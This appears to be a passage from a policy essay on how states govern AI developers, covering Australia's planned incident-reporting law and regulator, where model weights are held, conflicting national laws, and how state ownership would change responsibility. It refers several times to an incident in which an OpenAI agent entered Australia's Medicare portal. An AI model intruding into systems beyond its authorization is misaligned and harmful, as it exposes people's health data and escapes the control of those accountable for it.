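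In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. It plans to require companies to report such incidents, possibly make it a crime to fail to prevent them, and create a regulator that can test models and impose large penalties. It expects to introduce the legislation in 2027. Until then, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí*, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have both told parliament they would welcome a duty to report.

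Australia can fine OpenAI's local business or license what the company sells there, but it cannot take custody of weights stored in the United States, direct the company in an emergency or nationalize it. Most countries therefore cannot choose between permission and ownership. They depend on the United States to control its developers, and on the developers to tell them when something goes wrong.

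One answer is that the state where a company keeps its weights decides whether it may hold them, and the state where a model acts decides what it may do there. Cotra's rule about obeying the law could work the same way, requiring an agent on an Australian server to follow Australian law as well as American law. That would have covered the Medicare portal if the new laws had been in force. This approach fails when governments disagree. A company with one of Lee's letters of marque would be acting lawfully under American law while committing a crime in the country whose network it attacked.

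Foreign governments may also treat a private company as part of a state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It warns that a rival might attack first if it feared such a threat enough, and that a rival might believe American companies and the American government are closely linked even if they are not. The paper cites research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Those writers treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power, although the company was based in London and had an American parent.

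State ownership would make an AI developer's actions the state's own. When OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, Australia could treat the intrusion as a company's mistake and respond with a new regulator. If the US government had owned OpenAI, an American state agency would have broken into an ally's health system. China would have less reason than Australia to accept that such an intrusion was an accident.
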